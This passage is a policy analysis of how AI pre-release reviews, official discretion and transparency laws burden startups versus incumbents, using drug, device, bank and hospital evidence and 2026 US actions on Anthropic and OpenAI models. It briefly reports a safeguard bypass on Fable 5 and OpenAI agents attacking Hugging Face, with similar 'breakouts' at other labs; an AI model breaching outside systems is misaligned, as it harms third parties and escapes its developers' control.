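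The $45 million the entrant loses during the wait is the right figure for judging survival, because startups often raise money on the strength of a release, and the wait moves the release 45 days closer to the date when the cash runs out. It isn't an added cost of the review, though, since the entrant would have lost $30 million a month anyway and its researchers spend the wait working on the next model. Lost sales alone suggest a milder effect. They equal 12% of a year's revenue for the entrant and 1.2% for the incumbent, a tenfold gap, whereas a flat fee produces a hundredfold gap.

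The estimated loss of a quarter of the selling life also depends on rivals not having to wait. If every new model has to go through the same 45-day review, all releases come 45 days later and each model still sells for about 180 days. The entrant then loses that time only once, on its first release. But if developers abroad can release without a review, the entrant loses 45 days on every model.

### Reviews that overlap with ordinary testing

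Developers usually test a model before release anyway, and officials could do their testing at the same time. If a review takes R days and can start T days before the model would otherwise be ready, it delays release by R − T days, or not at all if T is larger than R.

If the entrant's own testing takes 30 days and officials start their review on the same day, a 45-day review adds 15 days of delay. That delay uses $15 million, or 4% of the entrant's cash, if the older model is still selling. The same delay costs the incumbent $82 million. A 14-day review adds no delay, but a 180-day review still adds 150 days, because overlap can save at most 30.

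Overlap also depends on officials agreeing to review an unfinished model. Developers may keep adjusting safeguards until shortly before release, and for biological misuse, safeguards are a large part of what an evaluator has to examine. If each adjustment restarts the review, the company has to choose between improving its safeguards and keeping its place in the queue. A rule that allows overlap therefore needs to specify which changes officials can review without starting over.

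### Predictable and unpredictable waits

Two reviews with the same average length can affect a small company very differently. If a review always takes 45 days, the entrant can apply early and time its fundraising to match. If it instead takes 18 days five times out of six and 180 days the sixth time, the average is still 45 days and most of the entrant's models would come out sooner. But a single 180-day wait with nothing on sale would leave the company with $81 million, enough for less than two months.

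If the entrant releases two models a year, it has a 31% chance each year of at least one 180-day wait under the erratic review. To be sure it could last through one, it would have to start the review with $279 million in hand instead of $70 million. The extra $209 million is more than its yearly revenue, and it can't spend that money on training. An incumbent that releases five models a year should expect roughly one long review a year, and it can keep selling its other models while it waits.

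Actual approval times vary a great deal. The 847 devices that Stern studied took 18.1 months on average, with a standard deviation of 15.8 months, and 693 drugs took 23.5 months, with a standard deviation of 17.7. If AI reviews with a 45-day average varied in the same proportion, their standard deviation would be between 34 and 39 days. This probably overstates the uncertainty, because a firm can foresee some, though not all, of the differences between a simple product and a difficult one. In one case Stern describes, Acorn Cardiovascular believed in 2002 that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

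Patents provide good evidence that waiting itself harms startups. The U.S. patent office assigns applications to examiners roughly at random, so Hegde, Ljungqvist and Raj (2021), in *Quick or Broad Patents?*, could separate the effect of a slow review from the quality of the invention. Delays reduced startups' growth, chances of survival and access to outside capital. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Prompt Patent Approval Spurs Startup Growth*, each year of delay cut the growth of employment and sales over the next five years by 21 to 28 percentage points, and a two-year delay did as much harm as a rejection. A startup can usually sell its product while it waits for a patent, so a rule that forbids sales during the wait could well do more damage per day.

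People on both sides of the debate over approval rules expect government to be slow. Mark and Scher (2025), who consider approval rules sound policy, warn in *Governing AI R&D* of "a mismatch between bureaucratic timelines and AI progress". Castro, who opposes such rules, points out that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, but this is a poor guide to how long a model would wait because aircraft certification runs alongside years of building and flight testing.

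A legal deadline can make the wait for approval predictable, provided that officials can't keep restarting it, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. An official who did the same merely out of caution could bankrupt a small company with a harmless product.

### Who waits longer for drugs and for devices

Most of the detailed evidence on waiting for approval comes from medicine. Researchers there have found that the first company to enter a market waits longer than later entrants for device approval, but not for drug approval.

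The FDA sorts devices into narrow product codes, such as stents that release a drug into an artery. Stern studied 847 high-risk devices in 249 of these codes, whose makers applied for approval between 1977 and 2007. Stern compared the pioneer, the first device in each code, with the first device whose maker applied after the pioneer's approval. After adjusting for the firm's experience, the medical specialty and the year, Stern found that pioneers waited 34% (7.2 months) longer for approval. Waits differed little among later devices, so almost all of the extra delay fell on pioneers.

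The extra 7.2 months was about 16% of the 3.8 years that a pioneer typically had the market to itself. Stern roughly estimates the cost of tying up capital for that long at over 7% of the total cost of bringing a device to market. A 45-day review would take up a larger share of a frontier model's lead over competitors than this delay did of a device's.

Stern found little evidence that the first devices of a type take longer to approve because officials need time to understand a new technology. The FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned defibrillators under new codes, and the first devices under those codes still took longer to approve, even though officials already knew the technology. The lack of written criteria seems to have mattered more. After the FDA published guidance on how it would judge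 nine types of heart device, approval times for later applicants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Only 15 devices in the comparison came after the guidance, and the true effect may be smaller because the data exclude applications still waiting for a decision.

Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010) found the reverse for drugs in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*. Among 1,080 new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2006 that the FDA eventually approved, those that came later to the market for a disease waited longer for approval. A rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of waiting. The difference between the first and second drugs is much smaller, just over a week by the estimate Stern quotes.

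In the 2010 study, the advantage for early arrivals depended on the disease and hardly at all on the firm. This suggests that pressure from patients caused it, rather than regulatory capture, in which established firms use the agency to hold up their rivals. People with an untreatable disease press hard for the first drug, and the pressure eases once they have one. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, a 2004 working paper by Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, gives the example of AIDS. Political pressure waned after the FDA approved AZT in 1987, and later drugs took longer to approve even though they were arguably better. An agency that responds to patients can therefore protect the first company in a market without any influence from that company.

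### Which pattern frontier AI would follow

The two patterns differ largely because officials know much better what evidence to require for a drug than for a device. Drug makers usually run three phases of trials in a familiar order, and the United States has regulated drugs for over a century. Devices range from pacemakers to breast implants, and the FDA has regulated them only since 1976. For a new kind of device, officials may have to work out what counts as proof while the first applicant waits. Patient groups can press for new devices too, but the time officials spend on this groundwork seems to outweigh any preference for speed.

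Frontier AI looks much more like devices. Reviewers have no standard biological evaluation to apply, and Carpenter and Ezell doubted that officials could define the product they were approving. No organised patient group would press for the first model either. Business customers might, but incumbents have the most customers.

The device pattern isn't necessarily bad for entrants, because a pioneer in Stern's data is the first firm in a category and may be a large, old company. The first developer to bring a new biological capability to a reviewer would probably be an incumbent. It would wait while officials worked out their criteria, and an entrant whose model reached the same capability six months later could use those criteria.

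Published criteria only help if they are ready in time and still apply to later models. The FDA received its first application for a drug-releasing stent in 2002 and published its criteria in 2008, after it had already approved four. If a generation of frontier models lasts 180 days, six years would span twelve generations. If AI reviewers worked at the FDA's speed, nearly every applicant would be a pioneer with no published criteria to follow, and the wait would be hardest on those with the least capital.

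Stern found some evidence that poorer firms avoid going first. Among makers of heart devices, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on the definition of constrained. The published version of the study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), reports the same pattern for small firms. This is a correlation, and small firms may have other reasons to avoid new markets, such as the cost of proving that a new kind of device works.

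AI is also unlikely to follow the drug pattern, in which an early product can hold its market for years while later ones wait for approval. An early AI model loses its lead to the next generation within months, and its developer has to apply for approval again.

### What approval rules did to small firms

Incumbents would go through review more often than entrants, and evidence from drug approvals suggests that this helps. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues examined 766 drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, including some that the FDA never approved. Larger firms won approval faster. For a firm with average sales of about $2.1 billion, growth to $5.8 billion was associated with a wait two months shorter. At the same proportional rate, the hundredfold revenue gap between the hypothetical incumbent and entrant would shorten the incumbent's wait by roughly nine months.

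The number of drugs a firm had already submitted accounted for between 30% and 55% of the large firms' advantage, while lobbying budgets and other signs of political influence did not consistently explain it. Officials who have dealt with a company many times are less uncertain about how carefully it works, and in the theory behind the study this can help even a company whose safety record is slightly below average. Drug reviews took about two years, so the nine months wouldn't carry over to a 45-day review of an AI model. The advantage of familiarity might still carry over, because officials have more chances to learn about a company that submits five models a year than one that submits one or two.

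*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas 1990) measured how FDA regulation, which Congress had tightened in 1962, affected American drug companies of different sizes. It used British productivity trends as a control for changes unrelated to the FDA. Smaller American firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest lost a little productivity but apparently came out ahead, because weaker competition raised their sales by more than enough to offset the loss. This matches the incumbent-protection argument, with p × g greater than c for the largest companies. The estimate covers the whole burden of regulation, including the cost of trials, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from delay.

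Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied what happened when the FDA made its review of some medical devices lighter. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence, while makers of Class II devices usually have to show only that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA moved 12 types of device, including some soft contact lenses, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and Rogers compared them with similar types that were not moved. Entry by firms that had never submitted a device before rose by 600%.

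The percentage is so large partly because the starting point was only 0.1 new firms a year for each type of device. Fiedler's *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* reports that each type gained about 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5, and that roughly 30% of the gain came from new entrants. The flow of new competitors was real but modest. The lighter review helped inexperienced firms most, with submissions rising by about 850% among the firms with the least experience of FDA delays and by about 50% among those with the most.

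Here too, delay is only part of the explanation, because moving from Class III to Class II also saved firms money. In an industry survey that Rogers cites, a Class III approval cost $75 million on average and a Class II clearance $24 million.

The safety results give only limited support for lighter rules on AI. Serious injuries did not rise by a statistically significant amount after the 12 moves, although hospitalisations may have. Rogers studied established products and estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes its problems more severe unless the type is at least about 30 years old. No frontier model has a track record close to that long. The findings support easing the review of capabilities that officials already understand more than they support skipping the review of new ones.

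### Whether transparency rules cause delay

Supporters of transparency rules can argue that these rules cause no delay because nobody has to approve anything. This is true for the entrant under SB 53, whose only duty tied to a release is a seven-item report due before or "concurrently with" the release.

The claim is a little less accurate for large developers. By the day of release, they have to finish any risk assessment their reports describe and any pre-release test their frameworks promise. A company that had promised an eight-week laboratory trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran would have to wait for the results. The company chose that test and can run it alongside others, but each week the test overran would cost the invented incumbent about $38 million in lost sales. The entrant doesn't have to do such an assessment, so any delay of this kind under SB 53 falls on its larger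 rivals.

New York's filing and fee duties come closer to imposing a wait, because a large developer can't deploy a frontier model there until it has met them. A company could be unprepared for them in its first January above the revenue threshold, but one that files and pays on time should lose no sales.

Europe's rules are more likely to delay the entrant, which would usually need an outside evaluation under the Code of Practice. It might spend weeks finding an evaluator with the right biologists and more weeks waiting for the results. Although nobody has to approve the release, the entrant could wait longer in Europe than under a pre-approval rule with a well-staffed 14-day review.

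## Judging how much discretion officials have

A developer can plan for a 45-day review if it knows what the reviewers will test. Planning is much harder when officials may refuse approval on grounds that the developer can't know or check in advance. Such discretion can shut out a newcomer even if the review is cheap and quick, because investors have to commit their money before anyone knows whether officials will approve.

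A rule against biological misuse needs some discretion. A fixed list of forbidden abilities would miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and a detailed public list would show an attacker what to look for. Six questions help to judge how much discretion a rule gives officials and whether it needs to give that much.

### Six questions to ask about a rule

1. Is the standard public? A developer that can read the standard can test its own model and fix what fails. The questions in a biological evaluation have to stay secret, but the threshold doesn't. Officials could publish how much a model may raise a beginner's chance of completing a laboratory task, and how they measure it.
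2. Must officials give reasons? Reasons tell a company what to change, and they let outsiders check whether officials treat similar models alike. If the details are dangerous, officials can explain them privately and publish a summary. That works better for incumbents, which already employ people with security clearances, unless the rule gives newcomers a quick way to get them.
3. Who carries the burden of proof? Biological evaluations often give ambiguous results, so whoever has to prove the case would probably lose.
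4. Is there a deadline, and what happens if officials miss it? A deadline that ends in automatic refusal protects the company much less than one that ends in default clearance.
5. Can a court review the decision in time? The hypothetical entrant's model sells for about 180 days, so a victory after a year is worth little unless the model stays on sale during the case.
6. May rivals be heard? A rival may spot a real danger because it understands the technology, but it also profits from a refusal. The company needs to see the objection and have a chance to answer it.

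### What a 20% chance of refusal costs

Suppose a startup would be worth $1 billion if officials let it release its first model, and nothing if they refused. A 20% chance of refusal lowers its expected value by $200 million, to $800 million, before officials decide. If a refused company could still sell its chips and contracts for $300 million, the expected loss would be 20% of $700 million, or $140 million.

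The damage grows when the startup has to raise money. Say it needs $300 million for training and would be worth $1 billion if approved, and its investors want an expected return of twice their money, or $600 million. With no risk of refusal, they would ask for 60% of the company. At a 20% risk, they would ask for 75%. At a 40% risk, the company's expected value would be $600 million, so the investors would need all of it and the founders would have no reason to start.

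Vague grounds make this worse, because nobody knows the true risk of refusal. If officials would refuse only 5% of models but investors can't rule out 40%, cautious investors would take $400 million off the company's value, although the actual risk justifies only $50 million. A clear standard could remove most of the difference without letting more dangerous models through.

It could also let developers fix many models that would otherwise be refused. Suppose 20% of models fail a known test. A developer could spend $3.6 million on biological evaluations, as in the compliance budget above, and perhaps another $20 million on better safeguards if its model failed. The expected cost would be $7.6 million instead of $200 million. Some models would still be too dangerous to release, but their developers might learn this earlier.

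An incumbent with five new models, each worth $1 billion and each facing the same 20% risk of refusal, has an expected loss of $1 billion. This is five times the entrant's expected loss, but the same proportion of the models' value. Having several products makes the incumbent more likely to survive. If the decisions are independent, the chance that officials refuse all five models is about 0.03%, and even then the incumbent can still sell its older ones. But the decisions may not be independent, because officials who distrust a company could refuse all of its models for the same reason.

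### How Washington controlled releases in 2026

In 2026 no statute gave the American government general power over model releases, but it influenced several of them anyway, mainly out of concern about cyberattacks rather than biological weapons. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which reportedly could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider government review before release for the first time under President Trump.

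The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, set up only a voluntary process. It told officials to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a covered model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the section setting up this process authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

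On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected security partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either one. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo, and it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

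Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to other sources, the concern arose because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

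Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal basis plausible but called the result a "standardless export letter". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. The rule that Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Customers who send prompts also never receive the model itself, so it is unclear whether anything was exported. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026).

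Court review offered little protection. The 2018 law that authorizes export controls exempts them from the main statute under which judges review federal agencies, so challengers have narrower arguments. One company sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, before a court would normally have settled a new question about the reach of export law.

Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change that list "at any time". On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that by then the company had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of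 cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models, dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report.

The government used the same power informally on OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices asked the company to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request before a release. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June. It said that it was acting at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

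On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" after testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the preview began. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gives cybersecurity as the government's concern, but Quartz (2026) also lists biology among the capabilities that drew scrutiny. A similar hold over a biological danger is therefore plausible.

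Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and showed it to selected companies, but did not publish it. People briefed on it told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day review, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to them.

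In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the President to publish the framework. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had read it.

The six questions show how far these measures were from a transparency rule such as SB 53.

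| | Export controls of 12 June | August framework, as reported | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public standard | No | No; the cyber benchmark is classified | Yes, in the statute, though some terms are broad |
| Reasons | No specific details in the letter | None that the executive order requires | The state must set out its case in court |
| Burden of proof | On Anthropic, which needed a licence | Unclear | On the Attorney General |
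| Deadline for officials | None | Up to 30 days of access | No wait before release |
| Court review | Narrow | No enforceable rights under the order | Yes, before any penalty |
| Role for rivals | Amazon's report prompted the order | Unknown | None in the statute |

### Who bore the cost and who knew the rules

This discretion first hurt two of the leading companies. Anthropic lost its best products for almost three weeks, and OpenAI had to delay a full launch by 13 days, while companies with weaker models kept selling. The August framework follows the same pattern. Axios' sources expected it to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. It also reportedly leaves out open models, and Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that this could help companies trying to catch up.

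An entrant that caught up would be more exposed than either leader. If the hypothetical entrant had lost its only model for 19 days, it would have missed out on about $10 million in sales on top of its usual losses, and its cash would have fallen by about $29 million, or 8%. It could survive that, but on 12 June its investors could not have known whether the ban would last 19 days or 190. Anthropic, by contrast, could keep selling its older models while it negotiated.

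Contact with officials seems to have mattered a great deal. Anthropic says it worked for ten weeks with several White House offices, the Treasury, Commerce and national security agencies. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington and kept them there to answer questions. In an interview reported by Fortune (2026), Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries. A startup would struggle to get that much attention from officials or to spare the engineers.

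Secrecy adds to this advantage because a company can't prepare for a standard it hasn't read. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes industry concerns that companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. Customers might then prefer models that have passed a government review, even though the law doesn't require one. Limiting employees' access for 30 days could also hurt a small laboratory that relies on its newest model to write code and run experiments.

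So far these are mostly predictions, several of them from companies or advocates with a stake in the outcome. No published evidence shows that an entrant lost customers or funding because it had not seen the framework.

Being well known to officials didn't protect Anthropic. The Pentagon had already tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls. The R Street Institute points out that the same technique worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no such controls. The government may have had information that it did not disclose, but without published reasons outsiders can't tell whether it acted on security grounds or out of hostility to the company.

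The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor he had invested in. Discretion would then favour the better-connected company, which could be a newcomer, so large companies also have a reason to want clear rules. In its June statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

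### Bank charters and hospital permits

In other industries, officials have long decided whether newcomers may enter. A new American bank needs a charter and, in practice, deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC must weigh broad factors such as the managers' character, the bank's earnings prospects and the "convenience and needs" of the community, so it can approve one applicant and reject another with the same capital.

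The number of new banks fell from about 100 a year before the 2008 financial crisis to about one a year in the early 2010s. Critics blamed regulators, who had become stricter. In 2009, for example, the FDIC extended the period of extra supervision for many new banks from three years to seven.

Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tested that explanation in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016). They used data from 1976 to 2013 to estimate how economic conditions affected decisions to open a bank. Low interest rates had narrowed the gap between what banks earned on loans and what they paid on deposits, and demand for banking was weak. They concluded that at least 75% of the decline in new banks would have happened without any change in regulation.

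The estimate implies that new banks should return when interest rates rise. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate above 5% in 2023, but fewer than 20 new banks opened in that year or the next. Something else was holding entry down, possibly regulation or the fact that many financial startups now offer accounts through an existing bank. Comparing the number of new AI developers before and after a law has the same problem, because chip prices and investors' mood can change in the same year.

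Hospital regulation comes closer to pure protection from competition. Under certificate-of-need laws, a company that wants to open a hospital, or in some states just add beds or a heart surgery unit, must persuade officials that the community needs it. Most states had adopted such laws by the early 1980s, largely to control costs, and many still have them. Existing hospitals can usually oppose a rival's application, and they can cite their own empty beds as evidence that a new hospital isn't needed. Officials enforcing a biological misuse rule have no reason to consider whether the market needs another model, so a drafter should remove any wording, such as a general "public interest" test, that would let them.

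Pennsylvania's certificate-of-need law kept competitors out of heart bypass surgery until the state let it lapse in 1996. *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad, 2010) found that the number of hospitals offering the surgery then rose by roughly half. The new programmes moved patients towards better surgeons, but they were expensive to set up, and the overall benefit to society was close to zero.

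The evidence on safety is mixed. Mary Vaughan-Sarrazin and colleagues (2002) studied more than 900,000 older bypass patients and found, after adjusting for differences between patients, that the odds of death were 22% higher in states without certificate-of-need laws. The average hospital in those states performed far fewer of the operations and so had less practice, but the states may also have differed in other ways. Vivian Ho and colleagues (2009) found that death rates fell further in states that dropped the requirement than in states that kept it, though the difference did not last.

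Entry into banking and hospital care can collapse or recover for reasons unrelated to officials' choices. Neither case isolates the effect of discretion, because applicants for a bank charter or a hospital permit also face fees, delays and capital requirements. The hospital evidence does show that a law can restrict entry considerably without clearly improving safety, especially where officials judge whether a competitor is needed instead of how dangerous it is.

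### The discretion left in transparency rules

Transparency rules leave officials some discretion too. SB 53 bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company cites its model's poor score on a set of expert questions and says the model gives no meaningful help with biological weapons. A year later, a laboratory trial finds that the model doubles beginners' success at growing a virus. The Attorney General could call the original statement misleading, and the company could invoke the law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

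The Attorney General also decides which companies to investigate, and an investigation can be costly for a small company even if it did nothing wrong. But officials have to persuade a judge before they can impose a penalty, and the model stays on sale in the meantime. For a company whose revenue has just passed $500 million, a 20% chance of paying SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of $200,000. That is a thousandth of the expected cost of the same chance of refusal for the startup worth $1 billion.

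This discretion probably burdens incumbents more than entrants. A large developer has to publish much more about danger, so an official has more statements to examine. An entrant can avoid most of the risk by saying no more than the law requires. This lowers its legal costs, but the public learns less, because an unclear rule about misleading statements gives every company a reason to disclose less.

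The entrant faces its largest potential penalty under a much older law, California's unfair competition law, which Attorney General Bonta used against OpenAI. It covers companies of any size and allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. Courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a false statement. If the entrant misled 100,000 customers about its safeguards, the theoretical maximum would be $250 million, more than its yearly revenue. A penalty that large is unlikely because a judge must consider the company's assets. The risk existed before SB 53 and would remain if the Legislature repealed SB 53.

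## What companies' lobbying shows about who benefits

Lobbying is some evidence of who benefits from a rule, because companies know their own costs better than outsiders do. Estimates of cost, delay and discretion are partly guesswork, so critics often infer that any rule the largest companies ask for must help them. But the largest developers have asked for some rules and fought others, and the details of their requests are often more informative than whether they supported a bill.

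### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial interests can back the same rule. His example was laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained a day each week without legal competitors. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and politicians could accept the bootleggers' support without mentioning it.

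Yandle's account predicts that the commercial party will care most about the form of the rule, even if the Baptists are right about drinking. Bootleggers gained from a law against selling liquor in shops, but a law that stopped people drinking would have ruined them. Similarly, an AI company seeking protection would want duties that reach small developers, exemptions for models already on sale, or a licence requirement for newcomers. It would have little reason to want expensive duties that fall only on itself.

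The groups that supported SB 53 for public-interest reasons are easy to identify. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than 50 registered supporters, including unions, children's advocates and AI safety groups. Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the list. It may have had both public-interest and commercial motives, so its requests have to be checked clause by clause.

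### OpenAI's changing requests

OpenAI's 2023 call for licensing fits the critics' account best. Sam Altman proposed licensing to senators two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the leading model. OpenAI would have needed a licence too, but it already had a product, revenue and the attention of Congress.

OpenAI didn't keep pressing for a licensing requirement. Axios (2025) reported in March that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and competition with China. If OpenAI had mainly wanted protection from competitors, it would have had more reason to seek the requirement in 2025, when it had more rivals. But a new administration had also made licensing much less likely, so the change is weak evidence about OpenAI's motive.

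In August 2025, while the California Legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the Code and had committed to federal testing, so the proposal would have spared it most of the new work. Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that large companies could meet more easily, whereas a company trying to keep out entrants should want those requirements to apply to smaller developers.

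OpenAI later described its position more favourably when Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company "has supported" SB 53. The 2025 letter does not mention the bill, and the committee did not list OpenAI as an opponent. But if California had accepted the letter's proposal, SB 53 would have added very little to OpenAI's duties.

In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, and to protect their own systems better throughout development. Constantin notes that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to disclose the attack, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. The proposed duty would have covered the Hugging Face attack,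 OpenAI's own worst incident.

The request could still help OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI has already paid much of that cost, so it would lose little from a law that made its rivals pay it too. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expanded rules could become a "moat" if they eventually applied to more companies. He added that the protections might also be necessary, and that both could be true.

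Whether a monitoring requirement would keep out entrants depends on which developers it covers. If monitoring cost $10 million a year and every frontier developer had to do it, the hypothetical entrant would spend 5% of its $200 million revenue on it. The entrant would pay nothing if the requirement covered only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI would then gain mainly against Google, Anthropic and other large rivals that had not yet built monitoring systems. Lehane wrote in September that national safety requirements should apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave out startups.

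OpenAI's federal proposals have also become less protective of incumbents since 2023. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) called for a national framework that builds on the state laws. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the framework would require a government evaluation before release, but the evaluators could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluators missed their deadline. This framework would be far easier on an entrant than the licence Altman had proposed, though it would protect the public less if the agency were short of staff. In September 2026 OpenAI also backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, its first support for a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's most demanding checks would cover only developers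 with at least $5 billion in revenue.

### Anthropic's endorsement and its own bill

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after legislators amended it again. Anthropic (2025) pointed out, as the company did in its letter to legislators, that the bill matched its existing practices, so it would have to change little to comply. It also praised the exemption for startups. Dario Amodei told KQED that Anthropic didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of" doing so.

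The changes Anthropic wanted next would have had mixed effects. It asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and safeguards, which under SB 53's structure would fall on large developers. It also wanted regulators to be able to update the rules, which could bring smaller companies under the rules with less warning. It accepted the threshold of 10^26 operations only as a starting point, because some powerful models might fall below it.

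Anthropic has answered the charge of protectionism by arguing that damaging the startup ecosystem "makes no sense for us". This is a good argument about startups that buy Anthropic's models, since Anthropic would lose customers if a rule ruined them. It applies much less to startups that train competing frontier models.

Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. David Sacks, a venture investor and former White House adviser, objected to the bill's computing threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

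The arithmetic partly supports him. Under the assumptions above, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Many well-funded startups could afford that. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $3.5 million in four years, so a fixed threshold would cover more companies each year. "Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, because most startups build on other companies' models and never train one this large. Adding a revenue or spending test to the computing threshold would answer most of the objection.

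By contrast, the draft's requirement to go to court first would help an entrant with one product. Anthropic had its own reason to want the clause, because the June export controls had taken its best models off the market.

### Trade groups, investors and open-weight developers

The clearest requests to put more duties on small developers came from critics of SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked legislators to focus on "model risk, not developer size". One of those associations, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, repeated the point after the bill became law. Its *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) criticized both states' bills because they "inappropriately focus on large developers".

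Without the revenue threshold, the entrant would have faced all of SB 53's main duties. But the associations also wanted lighter duties overall, including at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and CCIA opposed mandatory audits. The associations may not have wanted small companies regulated. A broader bill would have alarmed startups and might have been easier to defeat, as SB 1047 was.

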